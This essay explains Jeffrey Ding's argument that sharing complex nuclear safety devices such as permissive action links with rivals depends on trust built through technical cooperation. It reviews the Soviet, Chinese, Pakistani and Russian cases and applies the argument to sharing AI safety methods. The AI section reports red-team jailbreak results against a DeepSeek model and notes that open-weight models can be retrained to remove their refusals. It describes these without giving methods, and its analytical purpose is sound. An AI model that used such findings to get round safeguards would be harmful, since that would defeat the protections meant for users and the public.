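# Jeffrey Ding's "Keep Your Enemies Safer" and the case for sharing AI safety technology with rivals

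## The puzzle of withheld safety technology, and Ding's answer

*Keep your enemies safer* is an article by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in the December 2024 issue of the *European Journal of International Relations* (volume 30, number 4, pages 918 to 945). Ding asks why the United States helped Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia prevent accidental and unauthorized nuclear explosions, but withheld the key techniques from China and Pakistan. Hostility alone cannot explain the pattern, since the United States helped the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. Ding argues that one state can pass a complex safety device to another only if engineers on both sides already work together and trust each other.

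The article explains when such sharing is feasible but does not set out to recommend it. It discusses AI only briefly. Other works that use the same history, including RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), make the policy argument about AI more directly.

Ding studies emerging technologies and international security, and China's scientific and technological capabilities, according to the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. For "Keep Your Enemies Safer", he drew on archives and interviews with people close to the decisions.

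### What the devices do

A nuclear weapon has to go off when the president orders it and at no other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook. An accident, such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, can break the "never" half, and so can a person with access to the weapon but no authority to use it. Ding uses "nuclear safety technology" for devices and procedures that guard against accidental detonation, and "nuclear security technology" for those that guard against unauthorized use. The engineering differs because a person, unlike an accident, can study the safeguards and look for ways around them.

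Accidents have come close to detonating nuclear weapons. In 1961, a B-52 carrying two large nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, triggering all but one of the safety mechanisms in one bomb, according to Steven Bellovin's survey of the open literature, hosted by Columbia University. American design rules now allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance in each accident.

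An environmental sensing device (ESD) helps meet those numbers. It sits in the arming circuit and keeps the weapon from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real launch or release. For a missile warhead, those are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration, which accelerometers can detect. A warhead that falls off a loading truck doesn't go through this sequence, so it stays unarmed. An ESD also gives some protection against theft, because a thief who takes a warhead without its missile cannot easily reproduce the conditions of flight.

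In modern American weapons, the electronics needed for detonation sit inside a sealed region, and electrical energy can enter only through two switches called stronglinks. One responds to a pattern of pulses that a human operator enters, and the other to a pattern that the trajectory sensor supplies once the flight has gone as expected. The physicist Sidney Drell, whom Bellovin quotes, put the chance that a single stronglink fails to isolate the warhead in an accident at less than one in a thousand. If the two switches fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the required figure. This calculation holds only if no single fire or impact can defeat both switches. Designers therefore use two different switches with different patterns, and they add a "weaklink", a part that fails in a fire or crash and disables the weapon before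 the stronglinks fail.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without an enabling code. US officials first worried about allies. Before PALs, American inspectors in Europe found aircraft on alert with live American bombs aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpit, and the only visible sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The locks were meant to stop "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to documents at the National Security Archive. President Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to install PALs.

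PALs varied widely in sophistication, and Ding's argument depends on the difference. The Category A PAL, an early type for missiles, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, which the crew entered through a portable box plugged into the weapon. A 1961 design memo that Bellovin obtained describes a decoder inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuits and completes them only when the right signal arrives by cable. The memo called for a "relatively inaccessible location", but according to a later account in the same survey, the early PALs were simply attached to the weapon's circuitry, where a competent person could "wire around" them.

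A Category F PAL takes a twelve-digit code, and too many wrong entries disable the weapon. Designers moved the lock deep inside and wrapped the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. An attempt to cut through or bypass it leaves the weapon useless until the factory rebuilds it. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set one off without the code. Much of the detail remains secret, and Bellovin says parts of his reconstruction are guesses, but it seems safe to say that an engineer can add an early PAL to an existing bomb, while a Category F PAL has to fit the design of the bomb itself.

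### The case for sharing, and the costs

Suppose a bomb explodes by accident at an air base during a crisis. The government that owns it may mistake the blast for an attack and retaliate. A rogue launch is worse, because the target has every reason to think it was deliberate. A country that secures its own weapons well can therefore still end up in a nuclear war because a rival did not. This gives it a selfish reason to help the rival secure its weapons, and that reason is not much weaker when the rival is an enemy.

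Some of the people closest to nuclear weapons thought it obvious that the United States should share safety technology. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said of PALs that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this", and named Iran among the possible members. John Morse, a former Pentagon official who dealt with NATO, wrote in 1971 that he found it hard to understand why Washington had not pressed ahead with safety cooperation with France. Four American officers on a fellowship at Harvard later developed the idea into a policy in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They argued that the United States had learned nuclear safety through a long series of close calls, and that help could spare a new nuclear state from learning the same way. They also expected the help to give Washington influence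 that it might later use to slow or reverse the spread of weapons.

The older explanation for why a state would refuse to share safety technology, here called the balance of motivations, is that the state weighs what it expects to gain and lose. On this view, Washington shares when the gain in safety outweighs the expected losses.

Sharing safety technology can weaken the credibility of the United States' stand against new nuclear states. If it helps whoever builds a bomb, a government that is still hesitating has one less reason to stop. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, describe the other side of the dilemma, which is that denying countries critical materials makes it more likely that those who defy the regime will build unsafe arsenals. Frketic and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma by limiting help to states that already have the bomb, so that the help rewards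 nobody for getting one. This only partly works, because a government considering a bomb can see how Washington treated the last country to build one and expect the same treatment.

Help may also lead to riskier use, because an owner may deploy a safer device more readily. The nuclear literature counts this as a form of "vertical proliferation". Bellovin reports that America's armed forces resisted PALs for a long time, then accepted them because locked weapons gave them more freedom. In a tense period, commanders could scatter the weapons to protect them from attack or capture and still control their use. The promise of locks also had a political effect, allowing dispersal to resume after Kennedy had halted it. A rival's generals would probably also see that locks gave them more freedom. Whether the world ends up safer depends on how much the lock reduces the risk per weapon and how much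 more freely the owner then handles the weapons, and nobody can settle that in general.

Domestic politics can also discourage sharing. A president who helps an adversary secure its warheads is easy for political opponents to attack, and the law may let them block the transfer. When Washington debated giving PALs to Pakistan, officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, according to *New York Times* reporting that the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis reproduced in *No PALs For Paks* (2007).

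Ding does not dispute that these drawbacks matter, but he thinks the United States sometimes withheld safety technology even when the incentives favoured sharing it. Pakistan is the obvious candidate, since many of the US government's nuclear experts considered its arsenal among the most exposed to terrorists and wanted to offer the locks.

Defenders of the older explanation can fairly reply that, according to the same reporting, Washington also feared PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Once that risk is counted, the refusal no longer looks strange. But the size of the risk depends on the device and on whether the engineers explaining it know how to do so without revealing other details of the weapons, as well as on Washington's attitude toward Pakistan. A government could share the idea of a four-digit switch with a country it distrusts and lose very little. If so,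 two transfers to the same rival, under the same politics, can have different prospects, and national motives alone can't explain the difference.

### How complexity gets in the way

Ding uses the example of cars, where automatic emergency braking is far harder to give away than a seatbelt. A seatbelt is a strap, a buckle and some anchor points. It works independently of the engine and brakes, and a competent manufacturer who has seen one can copy it. Automatic emergency braking has to detect an obstacle, judge the closing speed and apply the brakes in time, without braking for shadows. It must also fit the sensors, software and brakes of a particular car.

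Ding uses "complexity" to mean how intricately a device interacts with the rest of the system it protects, regardless of its size or cost. By this measure, an early PAL is close to the seatbelt. A Category F PAL is more like emergency braking, since it has to work with the weapon's arming circuits and internal layout, and has to disable the weapon when a thief tampers with it but never when a soldier handles it normally.

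Greater complexity causes trouble in two ways. First, more tacit knowledge has to change hands. Tacit knowledge is know-how that cannot be fully written down and passes between people who work together, such as a sense of which test results are worrying or which tolerance on a drawing matters. A document can convey the principle of a coded switch, but not all the judgment needed to fit a tamper-proof lock to a warhead of a different design. For that, the engineers have to talk, probably many times, about specific problems.

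The risk of revealing secrets lies in those conversations. Engineers who advise a rival on fitting a lock to its warhead need to know something about that warhead, and their advice reflects how their own weapons work. Some of that knowledge would be dangerous for a rival to have. Bellovin notes that the protective barrier around modern American warheads detects X-rays, which an intruder might use to look inside, and that X-rays are also a possible defence against incoming warheads. An enemy who knew exactly what triggers the barrier might learn how to make American weapons disable themselves.

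Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that American components in their warheads could hide a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. A diplomat's promise would do little to ease that suspicion. Someone on the Pakistani side would have to understand the component well enough to rule out a kill switch, so the Americans would have to explain and reveal more.

How much a PAL reveals about the weapon it locks is debatable. Bellovin considered whether the two designs are so closely linked that one gives hints about the other, but found no support for this in the public record. He guessed that the locks contain little sensitive information, except for the tamper-resistant skin, which accounts for much of the difference between a Category F PAL and the early ones. If he is right, the sensitive part of the technology is the complex part, as Ding's account requires,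 but he was an outsider making inferences about classified hardware.

Engineers get past both difficulties through trust, which Ding says comes from technical cooperation, meaning regular, institutional exchange between the two sides' engineers and scientists. A single briefing or a summit communiqué would not count. Over repeated meetings, the specialists learn who on the other side is competent, which questions are routine and which are attempts to learn secrets, and how to describe a solution without describing the weapon it came from. Ding claims that robust exchange of this kind lets scientists pass on tacit knowledge while protecting sensitive information. Without it, they either say too little for the transfer to work or risk saying too much and their superiors stop them, so the transfer fails even when both governments want it.

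Ding's argument suggests limits to two older proposals. In 1999, after a coup in Pakistan, a friend of Lewis's published an article urging Washington to declassify basic information about PALs. Publication might well be enough for a basic PAL, but it would not be enough for a Category F one, because the most important knowledge can't be conveyed in print. Frketic and colleagues listed several routes for assistance, from contact between laboratories to an "open press release", and treated the choice as one to make case by case. If Ding is right, fewer of these routes work for complex devices, and only contact between specialists works for the most complex.

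### What the theory predicts

Complexity and cooperation combine to give four situations. The table assumes that both governments are willing, because even engineers who are friends cannot make a transfer that a government has forbidden.

| | Weak technical cooperation | Strong technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | Sharing succeeds. Documents, talks or a briefing can carry what the other side needs. | Sharing succeeds. Cooperation makes it easier but is not necessary. |
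| **High complexity** | Sharing fails, even though both governments want it. | Sharing succeeds. Engineers can pass on tacit knowledge and protect their secrets. |

Ding's explanation differs from the balance of motivations in the bottom left cell. A pure cost-benefit account predicts sharing wherever both governments favour it. The two explanations agree in the top row, so a case in which Washington shared a simple device with a willing rival cannot distinguish between them, although it can show that cooperation was not needed.

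The clearest evidence against Ding's theory would be a complex device that worked after being transferred between two states whose engineers had never worked together. The theory would also be weakened if willing governments failed to share a simple device because their specialists lacked contact, since complexity would then not be what separates easy transfers from hard ones. A failure despite willing governments and close cooperation would do less damage, because Ding calls cooperation crucial for complex devices, which leaves room for other causes of failure. A refusal by a government that never wanted to share would not count against the theory.

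These tests are hard to apply fairly. A device's complexity has to be judged from its engineering, as in the contrast between PAL categories, because inferring complexity from a failed transfer assumes the conclusion. Meetings between engineers can also be a result of the decision to share rather than a cause of it. Governments that have decided to help each other tend to send their engineers to meet, and those meetings then result from the motivations that the older explanation describes. Evidence for Ding's account therefore has to come from exchanges that began before the decision to share, preferably for some other reason.

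## The four nuclear cases and what they show

Ding tests this explanation on four occasions when the United States could have helped a nuclear rival: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. Having the same potential giver in every case removes some differences between them, but the results may reflect American habits more than sharing in general. Ding worked from archives and 20 interviews. The interviews matter a lot because a transfer that never happened leaves few documents.

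### The Soviet Union: a speech in Ann Arbor

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a speech on arms control in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He described how the United States guarded its weapons against accident and unauthorized use, including with PALs. More contacts followed in 1963, in Chicago and through Pugwash, an informal international network of scientists and public figures working to reduce the risk of war.

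The US crash programme to put PALs on weapons in Europe dates from June 1962, according to the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962), so McNaughton was describing a lock that the Americans had only begun to install. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked on how simple the concept of this early lock was. The simplicity matters to Ding because someone who hears that a bomb can have a combination lock already has most of the idea, and good engineers can work out the rest.

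Washington shared ideas but no devices. Ding infers that the Soviet Union adopted the ideas, but their influence is harder to establish, because the concept of locks was simple enough to explain in a speech and Soviet engineers may well have thought of it on their own. The case does show that two hostile governments can communicate a simple idea without regular contact between their weapons engineers.

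### China: requests, visits and the Cox Report

According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), China first asked for help in 1982, well before Ding's period begins. Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China dozens of times, so his recollections are a useful check on this case. Harold Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by 1982, toured China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for PAL technology. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials turned it down, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

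That reason looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire the bomb, but it defines a nuclear power as any country that tested one before 1967, which includes China, whose first test was in 1964.

By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China built its weapons mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict handling. The design of the warheads left plenty of room for help with safety. They did not appear to be "one-point safe", which means that there is no significant nuclear yield if the high explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off in a fire or crash.

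It is less clear how much the Chinese wanted that help. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China’s dangerous nuclear game*, visiting Americans found that neither safety nor security ranked near the top of China's nuclear priorities, and that China relied on "politically reliable" guards. But in October 1994 Hecker's hosts showed particular interest in working on both safety and security, and in 1996 China said it had tested a device with insensitive explosive.

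The contacts of the 1990s included nine American trips to China. Danny Stillman, who was both a weapons scientist and an intelligence analyst, made that same number of trips between 1990 and 1999, as Coll reported in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (2001). The figure may therefore reflect one man's travel rather than a steady exchange between engineers. Stillman collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese scientists. Of the five Americans on the 1990 visit, Hecker counts only two as full-fledged weapons scientists, and the other three had ties to intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew this and let them in anyway, "for their own reasons", as the Federation of American Scientists puts it.

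Yanliang Pan notes in the *Foreign Service Journal* that the visits gave the United States information about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, which later helped it estimate the yields of Chinese weapons. But engineers on both sides learn little from intelligence visits, even friendly ones, about how to discuss a lock without revealing details of the warhead it secures.

Ding reports confusion over terms, perhaps because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The Chinese also feared revealing their warheads' weaknesses, and the Americans feared revealing their own designs.

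In 1994, Hecker proposed that American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperate directly on topics including weapons safety. The State Department limited the first phase to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and a group drawn from six government bodies oversaw the contacts. Hecker says Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists in the process. The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration of ways to guard and account for nuclear materials, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

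A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox then concluded in the Cox Report that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, as Brandt and Hecker recount in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023). When the public version appeared in May 1999, China's cabinet staged a demonstration for the cameras in which a man downloaded details of American warheads from the internet, as Laris reported in *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data* (1999).

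A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had already found that Chinese spies had obtained classified warhead information, though China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. By Hecker's account, the panel also advised against ending scientific contacts. Washington ignored the advice, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

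### Pakistan: help that stayed outside the warhead

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 gave Washington an urgent reason to worry about who might get hold of them. The United States gave Pakistan about $100 million of basic help with nuclear security, but no PALs or ESDs. This fits Ding's theory well, because a country can train guards and buy detection equipment without telling anyone how its warheads work, whereas a lock or a sensing device has to fit the weapon. American and Pakistani weapons engineers also lacked the years of joint work that might have allayed Pakistan's fear of a hidden "kill switch".

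But American lawyers also had a much better argument against sharing than they had in 1982. Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon 31 years after the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty counts it as a state without nuclear weapons even though it has them. It is arguable whether giving Pakistan a lock counts as helping it acquire weapons, since a lock only restricts their use, but the officials who ruled on the question thought it did. Pakistan is therefore an awkward test, because Washington as a whole may never have been willing to share.

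### Russia: engineers first, agreement later

Ding traces the Russian case back to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, three years before the Soviet Union dissolved. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to check methods of verifying limits on testing. Some of the contacts between the two sides lasted. Paul White of Los Alamos, who had met Soviet counterparts during the negotiations for the experiment, became his laboratory's main contact for assistance to Russia in 1992, according to *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of participants' recollections.

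In December 1992, Russian specialists were in the United States to discuss storing material from dismantled warheads. On the sidelines, they asked to discuss the dismantling as well. White reported this to Washington and got no reply. Sandia, the American weapons laboratory that took the lead on safety, went ahead with its own money and got the State Department's approval for joint seminars.

In July 1993, six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg. By the end of September, the American laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total. The two sides had first discussed a framework for a formal government agreement only in August, and the agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), followed in 1994.

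The engineers first worked together on something else, then pushed ahead while Washington hesitated, and this order of events is Ding's best evidence. The order isn't entirely clear-cut, though, because the American government was already paying for the safe transport and storage of Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme.

*The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2023) calls personal relationships and trust "integral" to this cooperation, though people who built such relationships are likely to rate them highly. Rady Ilkaev, a senior Russian weapons scientist who took part, said in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* that the work went quickly partly because the top leaders of both countries had approved it, which spared the engineers most of the bureaucracy.

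One WSSX project, TOBOS, dealt with monitoring the containers that hold Russian warheads. Sandia recorded it under the title *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004). Ding treats the Russian case as a success with complex technology, but a container monitor sits outside the warhead and seems much less complex, by his own definition, than a Category F PAL.

American engineers also used a technique called "negative guidance". The Russians would explain how they meant to solve a problem, and the Americans would say only whether the approach was on the right track, without sharing drawings or describing their own device. Enough answers can still narrow down a design, so an engineer has to know which questions to refuse. The method also depends on a partner who can come up with a nearly right design unaided. Russian weapons scientists could do that, but it is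 less clear that Pakistan's could have.

### Other explanations that fit the cases

With only four cases, it is easy to find other differences between them that also match the results. The table lists two of these differences alongside the factors in Ding's theory.

| Case | Technology at issue | Contact between weapons engineers | Result | Nuclear power under the treaty | Peer of the US in weapons science |
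|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early PALs | Little | Idea shared | Treaty did not yet exist | Yes |
| China, 1990–99 | Modern PALs | Some, under tight control | Withheld | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | PALs and ESDs | Almost none | Basic help only | No | No |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety, container monitoring | Extensive | Shared | Yes | Yes |

The last column matches the results as well as Ding's theory does, and it needs one factor instead of two. Hecker himself stresses the difference between the Soviet Union and China. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, against about 45 for China, so Americans dealt with the Russians as peers, while the Chinese would clearly have had more to learn. A government risks less by talking to a rival that already knows most of the secrets. On this view, the older explanation, the balance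 of motivations, still holds, and the rival's existing knowledge is one of the things Washington weighs.

Ding has a partial answer in the negative guidance, because engineers would not have needed such a careful method if the Russians had already known everything. Ilkaev also recalled that the Americans were ahead in safety technology, so they had something to protect. Still, trust must be easier to build when a slip would do little harm.

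Politics may also explain why China had neither a good channel nor a transfer. Hecker had a strong backer in Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, but by his account most of official Washington feared Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Because of those fears, officials restricted the laboratories' contacts, and they would presumably have blocked PALs even if the engineers had been close friends. Ding's general reply to this objection is that Washington sometimes held back when its incentives favoured sharing. For China in the 1990s, that seems true of only some officials.

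Events after 1999 support Ding's argument more strongly. By late 2003, relations had improved so much that Secretary of State Colin Powell called them the best since Nixon's first visit. The Chinese weapons laboratory and Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, both wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, first wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Hecker reports that Brooks could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put both words in writing, and the weapons laboratories never restored their direct link.

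Technical cooperation can remain suspended through years of better relations, so it does not simply follow the state of diplomacy. But a political dispute kept it suspended in this case, and the engineers could not restore it by themselves, though they found partial substitutes. Stanford ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, and Brandt and Hecker explain that the organizers largely avoided the problem of sensitive technology by concentrating on threats and on what a security system would need to do.

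Civilian nuclear power offers a comparison within China that the four cases lack. From 1981, the United States helped China build its civilian nuclear safety regulation nearly from scratch, according to Pan. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or even years at the American regulator and the national laboratories, then returning to senior posts at home with what they had learned. Much know-how therefore passed to the same rival, in some of the same years, in a field where people worked side by side. This fits Ding's explanation, but it also fits the older one, because reactor safety gives away far fewer military secrets than a warhead lock. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security too, and the nonprofit NTI (2026) now helps continue the discussion through a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk unofficially.

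Russia after the Soviet collapse was an unusual partner. Its laboratories were very short of money, and Washington was afraid of what might happen to the weapons. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, Sandia's Roger Hagengruber recalls that his laboratory spent at least 80 percent of one government-funded account in Russia. Hecker went to China expecting similar turmoil and did not find it, so the need looked less urgent there. The sharing of warhead safety technology with Russia began only after the collapse, when both sides had exceptional reasons to want it. Ding can point out that the contact had earlier roots, since the Joint Verification Experiment came before the collapse.

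The dates are also a problem, because the one simple device is from the early 1960s and the complex ones are all from the 1990s or later. Anything else that changed in those thirty years could explain the differences that Ding attributes to complexity. Comparing China with Russia partly avoids this problem, since the two cases overlap in time and the technologies were at least roughly similar. The problem remains for the claim that simple devices are easy to transfer, which rests on the Soviet case alone. When China asked for PALs in 1982, officials could have offered an early type or a briefing on the principle. They refused on legal grounds, and nothing in Hecker's account suggests that they asked how complex the lock would be.

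Four cases also cannot establish that technical cooperation is necessary for complex transfers. If an irrelevant yes-or-no factor has an even chance of matching the result in each case, it will match all four by luck one time in sixteen. Anyone who tries a dozen such factors has about an even chance of finding at least one that matches all four. Ding's archival evidence and interviews partly guard against this because they can show what people at the time thought was stopping them, but they cannot rule out a counterexample elsewhere.

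In their 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes had resumed contact only in 1992, after a break of about three decades. If Russia did help, either the locks were simple or engineers can build enough trust in about two years. Very little about that cooperation is public, so it remains unclear whether Russia provided this help.

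## What the argument implies for AI safety methods

In 2020 Jason Matheny, who then ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also sat on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the US government to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and China, and to ask both to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. President Biden got a similar promise from Xi Jinping in 2024.

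Matheny later became president of RAND, whose 2025 paper on AI security draws on the history of PALs. RAND accepts that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, but thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting.

Ding's own, narrower conclusion about AI is that anyone who wants to share a "PAL for AI" has to match each kind of safeguard with the level of technical cooperation it needs. This advice is useful only to someone who can tell a simple AI safeguard from a complex one.

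### Two methods, two channels

The two examples here are an application of Ding's theory, but he does not sort AI methods this way.

Inspect is a software framework for testing AI models, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2024. A tester supplies tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for grading the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records the results. Anyone can download the code and instructions. The instructions leave out some know-how, mainly about how to interpret a low score, since a model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester presented it badly. But a competent laboratory can run its first test without the institute's help. Sharing the code also exposes very little, because it contains no model and testers can keep their questions and results private. In Ding's terms, Inspect is close to the early PAL, and publishing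 it on a website is a good enough way to share it.

A developer can describe in a paragraph the principle behind training a model to refuse help with making a pathogen while still answering biologists' ordinary questions. It is harder to decide which borderline requests to put in the training data, how many refusals to include without making the model refuse students' legitimate questions, and whether later training has undone the work. Engineers learn much of this by watching particular models fail. To advise a rival properly, they would need to know how the rival trains its model, and their answers would reflect how they train their own, including where its safeguards are weak.

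That is much closer to the Category F PAL, and on Ding's account it needs engineers who meet regularly and trust each other. The "negative guidance" that American engineers used with the Russians might work here too, since Chinese laboratories are probably capable enough for it. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Stanford figures that put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people compare answers. A lead of that size means the American model wins about 55 percent of those comparisons.

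### Sharing how to test, but not what to ask

The most detailed proposal for what to share is in Christina Knight and Scott Singer's *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). Like Matheny, they start from the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about nuclear locks. They propose that the United States and China discuss how to run safety tests while keeping the content of the tests secret.

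Red teams, which attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, could discuss how to design experiments, how to use other language models in place of human attackers, and how to test a model that can browse the web or write code. They would keep private the tactics that break a model. Knight and Singer apply the same rule to laboratory studies of biological risk. In these studies, people with different levels of expertise work in a controlled facility, and researchers measure whether an AI system makes them faster or more accurate than published literature alone. The two countries could compare security rules and the harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones, but they would not share how experts get the model to help.

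Knight and Singer would share the outer layer of safeguards, which includes content filters, limits on what an AI agent may execute, and restrictions on use. They would not share anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

This division follows Ding's idea of complexity quite closely, since a filter outside a model interacts with it much less than its training does. Ding sees a similar difficulty with testing. He told The Economist, in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), that data used to monitor safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for development. Both sides could avoid this problem by adopting the same tests and each keeping its own results private.

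The proposal has two weaknesses, though. First, Knight and Singer would hold back the effective attack tactics, which contain much of the tacit knowledge in testing. A red team that is well organized but doesn't know these tactics may try the wrong attacks and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Second, most Chinese models are open-weight, which means that their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A company can filter the version on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model can leave the filter off. The outer safeguards therefore do the least good for these models, and Knight and Singer rule out sharing the inner ones, which might do more.

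### Where the analogy strains

Even the inner safeguards protect a model less well than a PAL protects a weapon. People who download an open-weight model can, with some effort, retrain it to remove its refusals, and the model will still work. By contrast, a thief who tampers with a Category F PAL is left with a useless weapon.

It is also unclear what the United States would be sharing. By the time McNaughton gave his speech in Ann Arbor, the Americans had a lock that worked well enough to install. Knight and Singer describe today's AI safeguards as inadequate because they fail against skilled attackers and block too many legitimate requests. If neither country has a reliable safeguard, the two may have more reason to do research together than to transfer anything, and joint research probably needs closer contact than a briefing does. The work would also have to continue, because developers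 replace their models every few months, while a warhead's design can stay the same for decades. A refusal method that suited the last model may need rebuilding for the next.

AI safety methods also differ from nuclear ones in who owns them. Nuclear weapons laboratories work for governments, so officials could decide what Los Alamos or Sandia told the Russians. Private companies hold most of the best AI safety methods, so Washington cannot share those itself, and the companies have trade secrets to protect from each other as well as from China. But companies can publish methods without waiting for governments to negotiate, and they often do. According to The Economist, Baidu and other large Chinese laboratories have adopted open-source code, written by Anthropic's developers, that governs how AI agents communicate.

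Open weights make it easier to help a rival by testing its models. American engineers could never have examined a Chinese warhead without an invitation, but the US government tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model without one. Knight and Singer report that the model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When testers used standard techniques for bypassing safeguards, it gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. A foreign tester can publish such findings, and the developer can act on them without revealing more than it has already published.

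Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a model to give answers that people prefer, is the most awkward case for Ding's theory. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Over many rounds, the developers then adjust the main model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

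Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is complex by Ding's definition, because it changes parameters throughout a model and the result can't be removed and added to a different one. It still spread through publication, without the US or Chinese government setting up any exchange between engineers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in detail how they had applied it to a large language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Eighteen months later, in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Bai and colleagues at Alibaba reported that they had trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to tune their own chat models.

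A likely reason is that AI developers can fail and try again. If their first attempt at RLHF produces a rude or evasive chatbot, they can read its answers, change a setting and retrain it, and so recover much of the know-how that a paper leaves out. Weapons engineers who want to know how a lock behaves in a burning aircraft get far fewer tries. Companies were also willing to pay for failed attempts at RLHF because it makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, which is commercially valuable.

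Ding could answer that Chinese and American AI researchers have more contact than weapons designers ever had, since they attend the same conferences and many studied at the same universities. He could also point to tests in which a DeepSeek model had much weaker safeguards than its American counterparts. Chinese laboratories clearly have the written methods, so the difference might be tacit knowledge.

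It might also be a difference in effort. The Economist suggests that Chinese laboratories have been lax because their models are not yet powerful enough to pose the gravest threats, or because they lack the time and money for testing. Chinese regulators have long cared most about politically sensitive content. The two explanations are difficult to separate without an example of a Chinese laboratory that tried hard to match American refusals and failed. RLHF shows that a complex AI method can spread between rivals without official cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that the method works well once it gets there.

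For AI, a method's complexity alone is probably a poor guide to whether sharing it requires close contact. It also matters whether the developers have published the method and whether the other side can test its own version easily and safely. A refusal behaviour that a tester can check with a few thousand harmless questions may transfer fairly well through written material alone. Ding's theory seems most likely to hold for safeguards against rare and dangerous behaviour, which are harder to check by trial and error.

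### The official channels

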